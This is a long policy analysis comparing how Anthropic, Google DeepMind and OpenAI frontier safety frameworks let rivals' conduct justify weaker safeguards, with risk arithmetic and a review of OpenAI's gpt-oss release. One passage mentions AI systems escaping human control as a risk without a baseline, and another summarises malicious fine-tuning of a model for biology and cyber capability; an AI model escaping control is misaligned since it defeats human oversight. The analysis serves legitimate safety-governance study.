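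Karnofsky answers that the old policy distorted judgment more. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it could have been forced to stop, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models were not dangerous enough to cross one. With less at stake, he expects the company to be more honest about risk. The November determination is some evidence for this, since Anthropic declared that it had met its most serious threshold when it could have kept calling the matter uncertain. But it did so in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website.

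Anthropic's incentive to play down its models' capabilities and its lead over rivals has probably shrunk but not disappeared. If it calls a model highly capable, it may still have to delay or accept an outside review, and if it doubts its lead, it may still be released from a delay.

Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit that he misjudged Anthropic if it ever pauses for an extended period and gives up something important by doing so. A six-week delay is probably too short to settle the matter, but Anthropic has said it may extend the delay in January.

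## Which frameworks would allow weaker safeguards in the same situation?

The table compares each company's newest framework with two earlier texts: the last version of Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite, and the Google DeepMind version that contained the "may depend" sentence. The OpenAI column covers only the marginal-risk clause because the baseline-risk factor has few of these conditions.

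| | Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind 2.0 (February 2025) | Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival must have done | Passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and pose a serious risk to the world | For lower safeguards: not stated. For extra duties: fallen behind, shown that it is careful, or adopted a better safeguard | Failed to adopt similar protocols | Made a similar model public with few or less effective safeguards | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
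| Standard of confirmation | Not stated | "Clear" or "strong" evidence for the extra duties; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Rigorously confirm" |
| Public acknowledgment | Overall level of AI risk; audience not stated | Significant absolute risk, in Risk Reports | Not stated | Not stated | That it is making the adjustment |
| Who approves | Board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Not stated for the condition itself | "Appropriate governance function" | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse |
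| Relative floor | Not stated | Match careful rivals, if all of them are careful | Not stated | Not stated | More protective than the rival |
| Ceiling | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "An acceptable level" of remaining risk, undefined | Not stated; limits only the increase |

Four hypothetical cases show how these differences would work in practice. In each, a company has a model that could help an amateur make biological weapons, and it applies every safeguard its framework requires. In response to a rival's action, the company then asks whether the framework allows weaker safeguards.

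If a rival released a model that could help people make bioweapons and had no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards if it said so publicly, and Google DeepMind could accept weaker ones without announcing it. Anthropic has no clause for this, so it would have to amend its policy or rely on a loosely worded rule about deviations.

### A rival publishes an unguarded model

If a rival put the weights of such a model online without filters, OpenAI's clause would fit the case best. The rival would have released a system past the High threshold, and OpenAI could confirm this by downloading the model and testing it. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards "in that capability area," subject to the three conditions.

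OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for both. A rival's biology model could therefore lead OpenAI to loosen its filters on nerve agents, even if that model could provide little information about them. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this, provided that OpenAI assessed the chemical risk separately.

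Google DeepMind could also accept weaker safeguards under its current framework, because it considers them adequate once they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level. With the rival's weights public, that increase might be small even if Google's filters were poor. Google may also judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of similar models. A model that anyone can download has no protection against theft, so any security Google had would meet this standard. Google has commercial reasons to guard its weights anyway, and it probably didn't intend the comparison to include published models, but the wording doesn't exclude them.

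Under the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind had a weaker basis for lowering its safeguards against misuse. Its adoption of the framework could depend on whether organisations "across the field" adopted similar protocols, and one careless developer does not clearly represent the field. It had a better basis for lowering security, because it could adjust the recommended level if similar "widely available" models had not demonstrably caused severe harm. Google could have cited the rival's model as soon as its weights were published, since nobody would yet have used them in an attack, and would have lost that justification only after the model caused such harm. But its recommended security for such models was already the second-lowest of RAND's five levels, so it had little room to lower it.

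Anthropic could have invoked its footnote in 2025 if it had found that the release posed a serious risk to the world and its board had approved the change. The footnote also required that the rival lack equivalent safeguards, which would almost certainly have been true even if the rival had trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. To release a model past this threshold, Anthropic had to show through testing that attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help from it. It noted that a developer that published its weights might find this "difficult or impossible," because users could easily remove the safeguards. On that reasoning, almost any open release past the threshold would have lacked equivalent safeguards.

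Anthropic's current policy is stricter in this case. For models that help amateurs make weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time," and it expects to do so whatever other companies do. The policy rewrite therefore removed Anthropic's clearest permission to lower safeguards at the threshold its models have already reached, although critics attacked the rewrite for loosening the company's commitments.

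Anthropic may still have a way around this promise. It commits to keep its practices in line with what it describes in its Risk Reports, or else to report "noteworthy changes and deviations." It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. If a rival's weights were online, Anthropic could argue that slightly weaker filters would make no significant difference. That argument relies on marginal risk, and Anthropic needs the consent of the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role in "a decision to move forward." It is unclear whether weakening the filters on a model already on sale would count as such a decision.

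### A rival keeps the model to itself

In this case, the rival never releases the model, but its own researchers use it, and a leak reveals what it can do and how little the company supervises its use. The frameworks differ sharply on whether this would allow a developer to weaken its safeguards.

OpenAI's clause could apply before a rival releases its model, because it covers a developer that might "develop or release" a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would still struggle to justify weaker safeguards, because a leak is not rigorous confirmation and weaker filters on ChatGPT would probably fail the condition that the change not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

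OpenAI's baseline-risk factor is harder to interpret. It refers to "non-OpenAI deployments," which most naturally means released models, since OpenAI would look at public evidence of how well other companies protect them. But elsewhere the framework counts agents "deployed only internally" among the deployments OpenAI must assess. If "deployment" means the same thing in both places, OpenAI could count a rival's internal system toward the baseline without acknowledging anything. The narrower reading, which covers only released models, fits better with the framework's change log, which refers to systems "available on the market."

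Google DeepMind's current wording doesn't allow the comparison for misuse safeguards, because it covers only "publicly available" models. For security, one passage lets Google DeepMind lower its recommended level if similar "publicly available" models have weaker security. Another lets it find its actual security adequate by comparing it with "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles," which could include an internal model. Google DeepMind may have meant the same models in both passages. If it didn't, a rival's poorly secured research model could justify weaker security at Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind would have to guess how weak the rival's security was.

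The condition in the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework concerned whether other organisations had adopted similar protocols, so a rival's policies mattered more than the model itself. Google DeepMind did not say whether a rival would count as having adopted such protocols if it applied a good framework only to products it sold.

Anthropic's 2025 footnote applied earliest. The rival only had to be "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent protection, so Anthropic could have acted before the rival's model existed. Weak safeguards on the rival's internal use of the model would also have counted, since Anthropic's own deployment standards covered employees as well as customers. But the footnote's justification, that Anthropic's own models would add little risk, would have been hard to argue unless someone seemed likely to steal the rival's model.

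Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic would have no new reason to weaken its protections. Its promises to delay depend on who has "developed, or will soon develop" a highly capable model, so internal models count. But a model that is only good at biology does not meet Anthropic's definition of highly capable.

### When the company only suspects

A company often has only leaks and rumours about a competitor, and the frameworks differ on whether such evidence is enough to weaken safeguards. OpenAI must maintain its safeguards until it has confirmed that the triggering event "has occurred." In 2025 Anthropic could have weakened its safeguards based on a forecast. Google DeepMind has never set a standard of evidence, so a strong suspicion might be enough, though it could test a competitor's model if that model were public.

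Anthropic now sets a high standard only for evidence that would oblige it to do more. When the evidence about a rival is uncertain, OpenAI must therefore keep its full safeguards, while Anthropic is excused from an additional promise. If both companies wrongly suspected a careful rival of carelessness, OpenAI would be more cautious than necessary and Anthropic less cautious than it intended. OpenAI's rule is easier to keep, though, because maintaining existing safeguards takes fewer resources than building new ones.

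### A rival's safeguards fail outside tests

Suppose the rival sells access to its model and publishes a long description of its filters, monitoring and customer checks, but independent testers get weapons instructions out of the model in an afternoon. Whether a framework would then allow weaker safeguards depends on whether its criterion is which safeguards a rival has put in place or how well they work.

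In 2025 Google DeepMind wrote, in a single sentence, that its safeguards would protect society only if other organisations provided "similar levels of protection," but that its own adoption of them might depend on whether those organisations would "adopt similar protocols." The rival in this case has adopted protocols that provide little protection. Read literally, Google's condition concerned only adoption, so the failed tests would not have given it a reason to abandon its framework.

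Google DeepMind's current framework is also ambiguous here. It gives two examples, one of a rival with "few mitigations" and one of a rival with "less effective" safeguards. This rival has more than a few mitigations, but it would fit the second example if Google's safeguards held up better. Google could cite whichever example suited it, and could probably accept weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 standard was based on results. If testers had broken a rival's safeguards in an afternoon, those safeguards would not have been equivalent to Anthropic's, and Anthropic could have considered lowering its own. But Anthropic also required itself to find and fix such failures quickly, so a rival that fixed the problem within days might still have met the standard. Anthropic deliberately did not specify how many hours of testing a model should withstand, how much access testers should have, or what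 counted as a pass, so it would have had to decide for itself whether the rival had failed.

OpenAI would probably need more evidence than the testers' report. Its clause applies to a rival that acts "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to." The word "instituting" suggests putting safeguards in place, but OpenAI has committed to safeguards that are "robust and effective," so a comparison should consider how well they work. The testers, however, examined only the filters. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a model is safe from misuse: that users cannot get dangerous help from it, that monitoring catches them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. A rival with weak filters might still have caught and banned the testers through monitoring.

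The testers could look into this by recording whether the rival closed their accounts, how easily they opened new ones, and how long the rival took to fix the weakness. OpenAI lists similar measures among the possible ways to assess its own safeguards. If the rival did badly on all of them, OpenAI would have a strong case that the safeguards were not comparable.

OpenAI might still be unable to weaken its safeguards. The trigger depends on how the rival compares with OpenAI's commitments, while the relative floor depends on how the two companies' actual protection compares. If testers could also break OpenAI's filters in an afternoon, the rival might fall short of OpenAI's commitments and still be as well protected as OpenAI. OpenAI would then meet the trigger but could not lower its protection, because it must stay more protective than the rival.

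Anthropic's current policy would not let it weaken its weapons safeguards because of the tests. But if the rival's model were highly capable, the tests could free Anthropic from a different promise. Anthropic must match its competitors only if all those with highly capable models are "able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained." After the failed tests, this rival no longer could, so the promise would not apply even if every other competitor was careful. Exposing one company's weak safeguards might therefore allow another company to stop delaying. This is an awkward incentive, though testers should still publish their results because the rival may fix the problem.

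### A careful rival takes the lead

In the last case, the company is losing customers to a rival with a clearly better model, whose safeguards have withstood serious testing. None of the five texts would let the company weaken its safeguards simply because it has fallen behind. A rival that takes proper precautions does not trigger OpenAI's clause and would not have triggered Anthropic's 2025 footnote. Because the footnote would not have applied, Anthropic would have had to stop offering a model that it could not protect well enough, even with temporary measures, and replace it with a less capable one.

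The frameworks differ most on whether the company must try to match the careful rival. Only Anthropic's current policy requires this, and Anthropic must delay to meet the requirement only if the models are highly capable. If the leader is the only rival that has such a model or is close to having one, its good conduct is enough to oblige Anthropic to match it.

A model that is good only at biology would fall under Anthropic's weaker promise about individual safeguards. Suppose the leader's filter misses one attack in a thousand, Anthropic's misses one in a hundred, and Anthropic could match the leader's filter for about the same cost. Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match or beat the leader's rate, by any method, but could keep selling its model in the meantime.

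OpenAI has no comparable duty. It must stay more protective than another developer only if it has lowered its safeguards because of that developer. Otherwise it could remain less protective than the leader indefinitely, as long as its own safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The leader's safeguards would still matter somewhat, because a well-guarded model adds little to the baseline, and the Safety Advisory Group would then have less reason to accept weak filters on OpenAI's model.

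Google DeepMind has no obligation to match a careful rival either. If the leader secured its weights at level 4, Google DeepMind could still follow its own recommendation by securing a model that could help make bioweapons at level 2+. The 2025 sentence came closer to a promise to match rivals, because careful rivals would have removed the stated reason for not adopting the framework, but Google DeepMind did not promise to adopt it in that case.

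Good conduct by rivals could also justify less security. In its recommendations for companies with AI that automates research, Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as "threats to each other's model weights" and would instead defend against the strongest attackers outside the regime. This makes some sense, because a careful company that stole a model would presumably still guard it. But this would require a functioning regime, not just one careful leader.

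### What "comparable" and "similar" leave open

Several of these results depend on words the companies have not defined. Google DeepMind added a glossary in April 2026 that explains its thresholds and types of assessment, but not "similar," "few" or "publicly available." In most of the cases above, a company could defend more than one reading in good faith.

"Comparable" is hard to apply because OpenAI's commitments are most specific about security, which is hard for outsiders to inspect at a rival company. OpenAI lists security practices it will require for any model past the High threshold, such as multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and regular independent audits. An assessor could check a rival against that list, but companies keep much of their security secret. Outsiders can test a rival's filters, but OpenAI describes its examples of safeguards against misuse as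 illustrations and warns readers not to treat them as "a definitive checklist."

The term "equivalent" in Anthropic's 2025 footnote had a related problem at the higher thresholds, where the danger was greatest. Anthropic expected to require stricter safeguards for models that could substantially help state weapons programs but had not yet specified them, so nobody could have judged whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent.

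Google DeepMind's "similar" could mean at least three things: that two models have passed the same threshold, that their abilities are not "meaningfully different," or that they have similar "risk profiles." For example, a rival model might give excellent advice on growing a pathogen but be unable to order materials, while a Google model can do both. Both models might be past the threshold for weapons, but someone planning an attack would find the difference meaningful.

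"Risk profile" may be the loosest of the three. A mediocre model with no safeguards could be about as dangerous as a very capable one with good filters, so their risk profiles might be similar despite their different abilities. Google could then compare the security of its best model with that of a much weaker one. Google probably didn't intend this, but the phrase appears in the text as an alternative to "similar capabilities", so it should cover something that "similar capabilities" does not.

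The meaning of "publicly available" matters for models that companies release in stages. OpenAI, for example, at first limited advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers. It is unclear whether Google could cite a dangerous model to justify weaker safeguards if a rival sold that model only to a few hundred vetted companies. In 2025 Google DeepMind defined "general availability" for its own releases as public use without significant restrictions on users. Applying that definition to other companies' models would have excluded a rival's restricted release.

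It is also unclear who counts as a rival. OpenAI's clause covers "another frontier AI model developer." Hobbyists who removed the safeguards from a published model would probably not qualify, although the company that published the weights might. OpenAI's baseline factor covers any deployment by someone else, and Google's comparison covers any public model from outside Google, so both could include the hobbyists' version. Because safeguards are easy to remove from models with published weights, a company could often find an unguarded model to cite.

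Anthropic's definition of "highly capable" is difficult to apply to other companies. One way for Anthropic to meet the threshold is for its models to be able to replace "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost. To judge a competitor, Anthropic would have to decide whether the competitor's models must be able to replace Anthropic's staff or the competitor's own. A company with a small research team might be able to replace its own staff well before it could replace Anthropic's. The choice could decide whether Anthropic was in the lead, and therefore whether it had to delay.

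Each company's own staff settle such questions. Anthropic, for instance, gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of interpreting its policy. The paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The companies could keep the clauses but leave less room for interpretation. OpenAI, for example, could say that a rival's safeguards are not comparable if the same testers, with the same time and access, get past them much more often than they get past OpenAI's.

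## Does any limit on total risk remain?

No current framework sets a level of total risk at which the company must stop regardless of what its rivals do. Several passages seem to set one because they contain words such as "overall," "absolute" and "acceptable," but the commitments in them are usually weaker.

### Four kinds of promise

Suppose the fireworks seller had made one of four promises before the other shop stopped checking ages. A ceiling would let her sell only while the town had fewer than 20 burns a year. A test of added risk would let her relax her rules only if that caused fewer than five extra burns. A relative floor would require her to always check ages more carefully than the other shop. A duty to report would require her to post the burn count in her window.

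Once the other shop stops checking and the number of burns reaches 100, only the ceiling makes her stop selling. The test of added risk lets her stop checking ages, since that adds only three burns. The relative floor lets her replace identity checks with a quick look at the customer's face, because the other shop doesn't even do that. The duty to report lets her do anything if she updates the sign.

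Risk ceilings are common in other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of dying per year of operation. These limits apply to each aircraft or plant, so total deaths can still rise as the industry grows, but a competitor's bad record does not loosen them. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

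At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies, including these three, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies could define the thresholds by what a model can do instead of how much risk it poses, and these three mainly did so. A capability threshold can still serve as a limit on risk if the company shows that the attached safeguards keep risk below a stated level. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses whether companies show this, and gave one developer 10 percent, partly because it had not justified why the risk remaining after safeguards would be tolerable.

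The table sorts the main passages by what they commit the company to.

| Wording | What it commits the company to |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: lowering safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk" | A test of added risk |
| OpenAI: "more protective than the other AI developer" | A relative floor |
| OpenAI: "halt further development" at the Critical level | Close to a ceiling, but it ends once OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
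| Google DeepMind: remaining risk at "an acceptable level" | Mostly a test of added risk, with no number |
| Google DeepMind: security that can "match or exceed" that of similar models | Nothing further, since matching is enough |
| Anthropic, 2025: reduce risk "to acceptable levels" | A ceiling on its own models, with no number, which the footnote about rivals could lift |
| Anthropic, 2026: acknowledge significant risks "in absolute terms" | A duty to report |
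| Anthropic, 2026: "meet or exceed" its competitors' overall protection | A relative floor, if all the relevant competitors are careful |
| Anthropic, 2026: a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained" | A ceiling on its own models, with no number, while it is clearly in the lead |

Google DeepMind's "acceptable level" applies to the increase in the likelihood of harm, so a release could pass even if the total likelihood were very high.

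Anthropic comes closest to measuring absolute risk with its Risk Reports, but it has not said what level of risk would be unacceptable regardless of the benefits.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, misstates two of these clauses in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, making them look stricter than they are. It credits Anthropic with a commitment to keep "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer," but the footnote on rivals in Anthropic's 2025 policy contains no such commitment. It also reports that OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that lowering its safeguards would not add meaningful risk. In OpenAI's text, that standard applies to what the rival has done, and OpenAI need only "assess" the effect on risk.

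### Why a test of added risk lets the total climb

Let B be the risk from everyone else's models, a the risk from OpenAI's model with full safeguards, and b the risk from the same model with weaker ones. If the risks add up, the overall risk is B + a before the change and B + b after it. The increase is b − a, which does not depend on B. OpenAI's condition could therefore hold whether everyone else's models posed a risk of 1 percent or 50 percent.

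B also changes over time, partly because other companies apply the same test. Here is an example with invented numbers. At first, AI brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A rival then releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and the risk rises to 5 percent. In response, five other companies each loosen their safeguards three times. Each time, each company adds 0.3 percentage points, which it judges not to be meaningful.

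| Stage | Yearly risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 1% | 10% |
| After the rival's release | 5% | 40% |
| After the first round of loosening | 6.5% | 49% |
| After the second round | 8% | 57% |
| After the third round | 9.5% | 63% |

The five companies have now added more risk than the reckless rival did, though each of their 15 decisions passed the test. A 2 percent ceiling on total risk would have barred all 15, because the total was already 5 percent when the first company acted.

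Total risk can grow even more if a company judges what is "meaningful" as a share of the current risk. The first step of 0.3 percentage points is 6 percent of the current total and the last is only about 3 percent, so the same step looks smaller as the danger grows. If each company accepted any increase of up to 6 percent of the current total, 15 such steps would raise the yearly risk to about 12 percent.

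If the rival then repaired its safeguards and removed the four points it had added, the risk would still be 5.5 percent. Each of the five companies could now cite the other four to justify the risk it adds. OpenAI's promise to "keep" its safeguards above the rival's might oblige it to tighten them again, but a test of added risk alone would not.

The companies avoid this problem when they decide whether a model is dangerous, because they use fixed baselines. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind let the baseline move when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's baseline is less clear. Under its latest policy, models that help amateurs make weapons should not make users "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not specify whether that means more likely than without AI or more likely than with a rival's unguarded model.

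*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers across the industry don't consistently state which baseline they use. It warns of the same gradual rise in risk, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep." Both papers date from 2025, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still asks how developers could apply their risk acceptance criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

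A company could fix much of this without a ceiling by adding up its own changes. If each of the five companies had limited itself to half a point of added risk in total since the rival's release, each would have stopped after one round, and the risk would have stayed at 6.5 percent.

"Meaningful" would still need a definition. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a "substantial" increase should be greater than a detectable one. This is a reasonable standard for an experiment that compares how well novices plan an attack with and without a model. But nobody could detect a difference of 0.3 points in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so all 15 steps would pass.

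### When the added risk really is near zero

In some cases, a company's safeguards make almost no difference. Suppose the rival in the example has published its model's weights, and the four points of risk come entirely from people who use the model to plan attacks. Suppose also that 99 of every 100 people who would misuse such a model already have the rival's and can run it. If another company then removes its own safeguards, it helps one more person in 100 and adds about 0.04 points. A second company that did the same would add even less, because almost nobody would be left to help, so the risk would not climb steadily to 9.5 percent.

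Suppose that only 60 in 100 attackers can use the rival's model, because the others have never heard of it or don't have the hardware. An easy-to-use chatbot without safeguards could reach the other 40 and add up to 2.7 points. So the same decision could be harmless or terrible depending on how many attackers can use the rival's model, which the company probably doesn't know.

The added risk would be near zero only if the rival's model is at least as useful to attackers, attackers know about it and can easily switch to it, and having a second model gives them no extra help. Williams and colleagues doubt that all these conditions would hold. They point out that an attacker might choose a famous model over a more dangerous but less well-known one, so weakening the famous model's safeguards could matter a lot.

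The rival's model must also remain available. Nobody can recall published weights, but a company that sells access to its model can repair its filters in a week. If it does, another company that had lowered its safeguards would be the new weak point until it raised them again.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, but finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available. It also says that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm an open model will do, because people can later train it further and weaken its protections.

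This reasoning depends on attackers choosing between models, so it fails for harm that reaches people through the model they already use. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice and chatbots that assist suicide attempts. A second careless chatbot still endangers its own users, even if a rival's chatbot already gives dangerous advice. Most such harm is less severe than the harm the three frameworks cover, but it shows that the near-zero case is a special one.

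It also works poorly for AI systems that escape human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates added risk by first using historical rates, case studies and expert judgment to work out how likely a harm is without the help of language models. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline.

### Arguments for and against judging by marginal risk

The best reason to judge by marginal risk is that safeguards are worth having only for the harm they prevent. A strict filter on biology questions also turns away students and vaccine researchers. If everyone the filter stops can quickly download a more dangerous model, it turns those people away without making the public safer. The money spent on the filter might do more good elsewhere, such as in pandemic preparation.

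A ceiling on total risk would not solve this. In the example, a 2 percent ceiling would have kept the five careful companies from making things worse, but the risk would have stayed at 5 percent because the ceiling could not bind the rival. A strict ceiling could even stop a careful company from releasing a well-guarded model that helped defenders and lowered total risk. Anthropic's collective-action argument is a broader version of this objection. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed standards could handicap companies that follow them when others do not, and that such standards do not account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI.

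Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Researchers can give two groups different tools and compare how far they get, but they can't run a similar experiment to find the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues consider this the main weakness of risk limits, because estimates are still highly unreliable and a company under a numerical limit has an incentive to produce a low one. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for any decision. They also regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk limits.

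These arguments are good reasons to ask how much a safeguard achieves, but weaker reasons to make marginal risk the only limit. Under that limit, each company treats its competitors' behaviour as fixed, even though they are partly responding to what it does. Williams and colleagues point to biosecurity, where people sometimes reason that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds little risk. Those laboratories work under strict government oversight, which AI developers mostly lack.

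The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* uses a similar comparison to argue the opposite. If your laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, learning that another laboratory is equally careless doesn't make your conduct acceptable. This argument is right about accidents, since each laboratory can have its own leak, but it is less convincing about information, which an attacker needs to obtain only once.

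The author also notes that a company can pass any test of added risk by taking smaller steps. He suggests limiting the rate at which a company may add risk, but says he has not seen anyone propose such a limit. He calls the concept of added risk anti-cooperative, because companies could instead agree not to build any system that poses an unacceptable risk.

A commenter objected that the author had overestimated how much risk each company adds. In the commenter's simplified model, each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, and there is a 90 percent chance that its goals are bad enough for it to kill everyone. The chance of disaster is 86.4 percent with two developers and about 89.3 percent with three, so the third adds only 2.9 points.

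The arithmetic is correct, but it shows the problem with judging each developer only by the risk it adds. Each of the three could truthfully say that its participation adds just 2.9 points. Those shares total less than nine points, and no one would be accountable for the other 80. The commenter, who calls the scenario terrible, agrees that such a calculation ignores the possibility of coordination.

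Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in the law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines in turn, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every owner liable.

How much risk a second company adds also depends on whether the companies would fail for the same reasons. A second risky model could double the chance of an escape, as in the example from Williams and colleagues, only if the two would fail independently. If the danger comes entirely from a flaw in a method both companies use, the second model adds almost nothing, because either both models have the flaw or neither does. The real situation is probably between these two cases, and competition between the companies could raise the risk in either.

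A company could combine the two approaches by judging changes by added risk while total risk is below a ceiling, and making only changes that add no risk once the total is above it. In the example, this would have held the total at 5 percent while still allowing a well-guarded model that made the world safer. The drawback is that a company would have to hold back a slightly risky model for the sake of a small benefit. But the only alternative in the frameworks is to trust that the companies' small additions to risk will add up to a small total.

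### What a relative floor can stop

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it cites limits the damage in a different way. If several companies made this promise, and their safeguards could be scored on a single scale, they could not cite one another in a circle. If company A lowered its safeguards because of company B, A would still have to score higher than B, so B could not then cite A. Each of these companies could cite only a lower-scoring one, so any chain of citations among them would have to end with a developer that had lowered its safeguards without citing anyone.

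Two companies that have made this promise therefore cannot cause each other to lower their protections. If their levels of protection start at 90 and 85, and a developer without such a promise is at 20, both may drop to just above 20 but no lower. The least protective developer without the promise determines how low the others can go.

A floor also does little to limit total risk. In the numerical example, the rival added four points of risk and each of the other five companies added only 0.9 over three rounds, so all five remained more protective than the rival. The five could each have added almost four points without breaching the floor, which would have taken the yearly risk to nearly 25 percent. Only the test of added risk would have prevented this.

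It therefore matters whose safeguards a company uses as its reference. Williams and colleagues report that in European transport, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the reference is good practice. OpenAI's reference is the careless developer that prompted the change, whereas Anthropic's, when it applies, is its careful competitors. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies commit to standards as stringent as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to judge. This could keep companies' safeguards steady if the baseline meant what most companies do, but it would be no better than OpenAI's floor if it meant the weakest safeguards on the market.

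The floor depends on each company judging the others correctly. Suppose A's and B's safeguards both score 80, but each company scores the other ten points too low because it cannot see the other's monitoring. A sees B at 70 and drops to 71. B then sees A at 61 and drops to 62. A sees B at 52 and drops to 53, and B follows to 44. Each company has kept its promise in good faith at every step, yet the safeguards have fallen by almost half. An error this small might not lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards, because it would first have to conclude that the other company's safeguards were not comparable to its own.

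A larger margin would prevent this. If each company promised to stay at least ten points above its estimate of the other, A would estimate B at 70 and have to stay at 80, so the decline would never begin. The margin only needs to be as large as the likely error. OpenAI promised to be "more protective," which even a tiny margin would satisfy.

Even with perfect information, two companies that measured protection differently could each honestly consider itself the more protective and cite the other as a reason to relax its own safeguards. For example, one might have excellent filters and mediocre security, and the other the reverse.

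## Has any company used its clause, and could outsiders tell?

None of the three companies appears to have announced lowering a safeguard because of a rival. Outsiders would know if OpenAI used its marginal-risk clause as written, because the clause requires a public acknowledgment. They could not tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had considered rivals' models in an ordinary release decision, and they have few ways to check what any company believes about its rivals.

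The evidence that a company has not used its clause is strongest for Anthropic, which keeps a public log of changes to its policy. The entries up to May 2026 show no safeguard lowered because of another developer. For later months, and for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only evidence is the lack of any known announcement. A line-by-line search of every system card and model report might still turn up a contrary statement.

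### Why a clause might go unused

A company can lower a safeguard only once it has a model that needs one. Anthropic reached that point in May 2025, when it adopted its ASL-3 protections, and it deleted its footnote about rivals in February 2026. Anthropic therefore had only about nine months in which it could have used the footnote to weaken a protection already in place.

Anthropic came closest to declaring that it had used its clause in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and gave up its promise of stronger safeguards on future models. What competitors might do was a large part of its explanation. Because it amended the policy, it didn't need to use the footnote.

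Companies may often prefer to change a threshold rather than invoke a competitor clause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't. If he is right, companies will rarely use the clauses, since a company that redefines a threshold doesn't have to mention its rivals.

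### OpenAI's open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It considered comparisons with rivals when making that decision, but did not invoke its clause.

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so OpenAI first tried the kind of training an attacker might do. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden data.

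They then compared gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's own services, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. Even after the malicious training, gpt-oss did worse than o3. They also compared it with open-weight models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open models but did not substantially advance them. They wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

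The first comparison would have been enough under the Preparedness Framework. A model below High does not need the safeguards that High requires, so OpenAI had no safeguards to lower and no such change to acknowledge. OpenAI chose to add the second comparison as a test of marginal risk. According to the models' system card, on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model came close to matching the maliciously trained gpt-oss. The rival models had not had the same training, which would presumably have raised their scores, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

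OpenAI made this argument in public, with named models and test scores, which is more than its framework requires when staff weigh the baseline risk. But the case was unusually easy because OpenAI could download the rival models and run them itself, and it didn't need to compare safeguards, which users can remove from any published model. The release doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if both gpt-oss and a rival's open model had crossed the High threshold, the situation the clause was written for. It also changed the baseline, since the next developer to publish a model could count gpt-oss among those already available.

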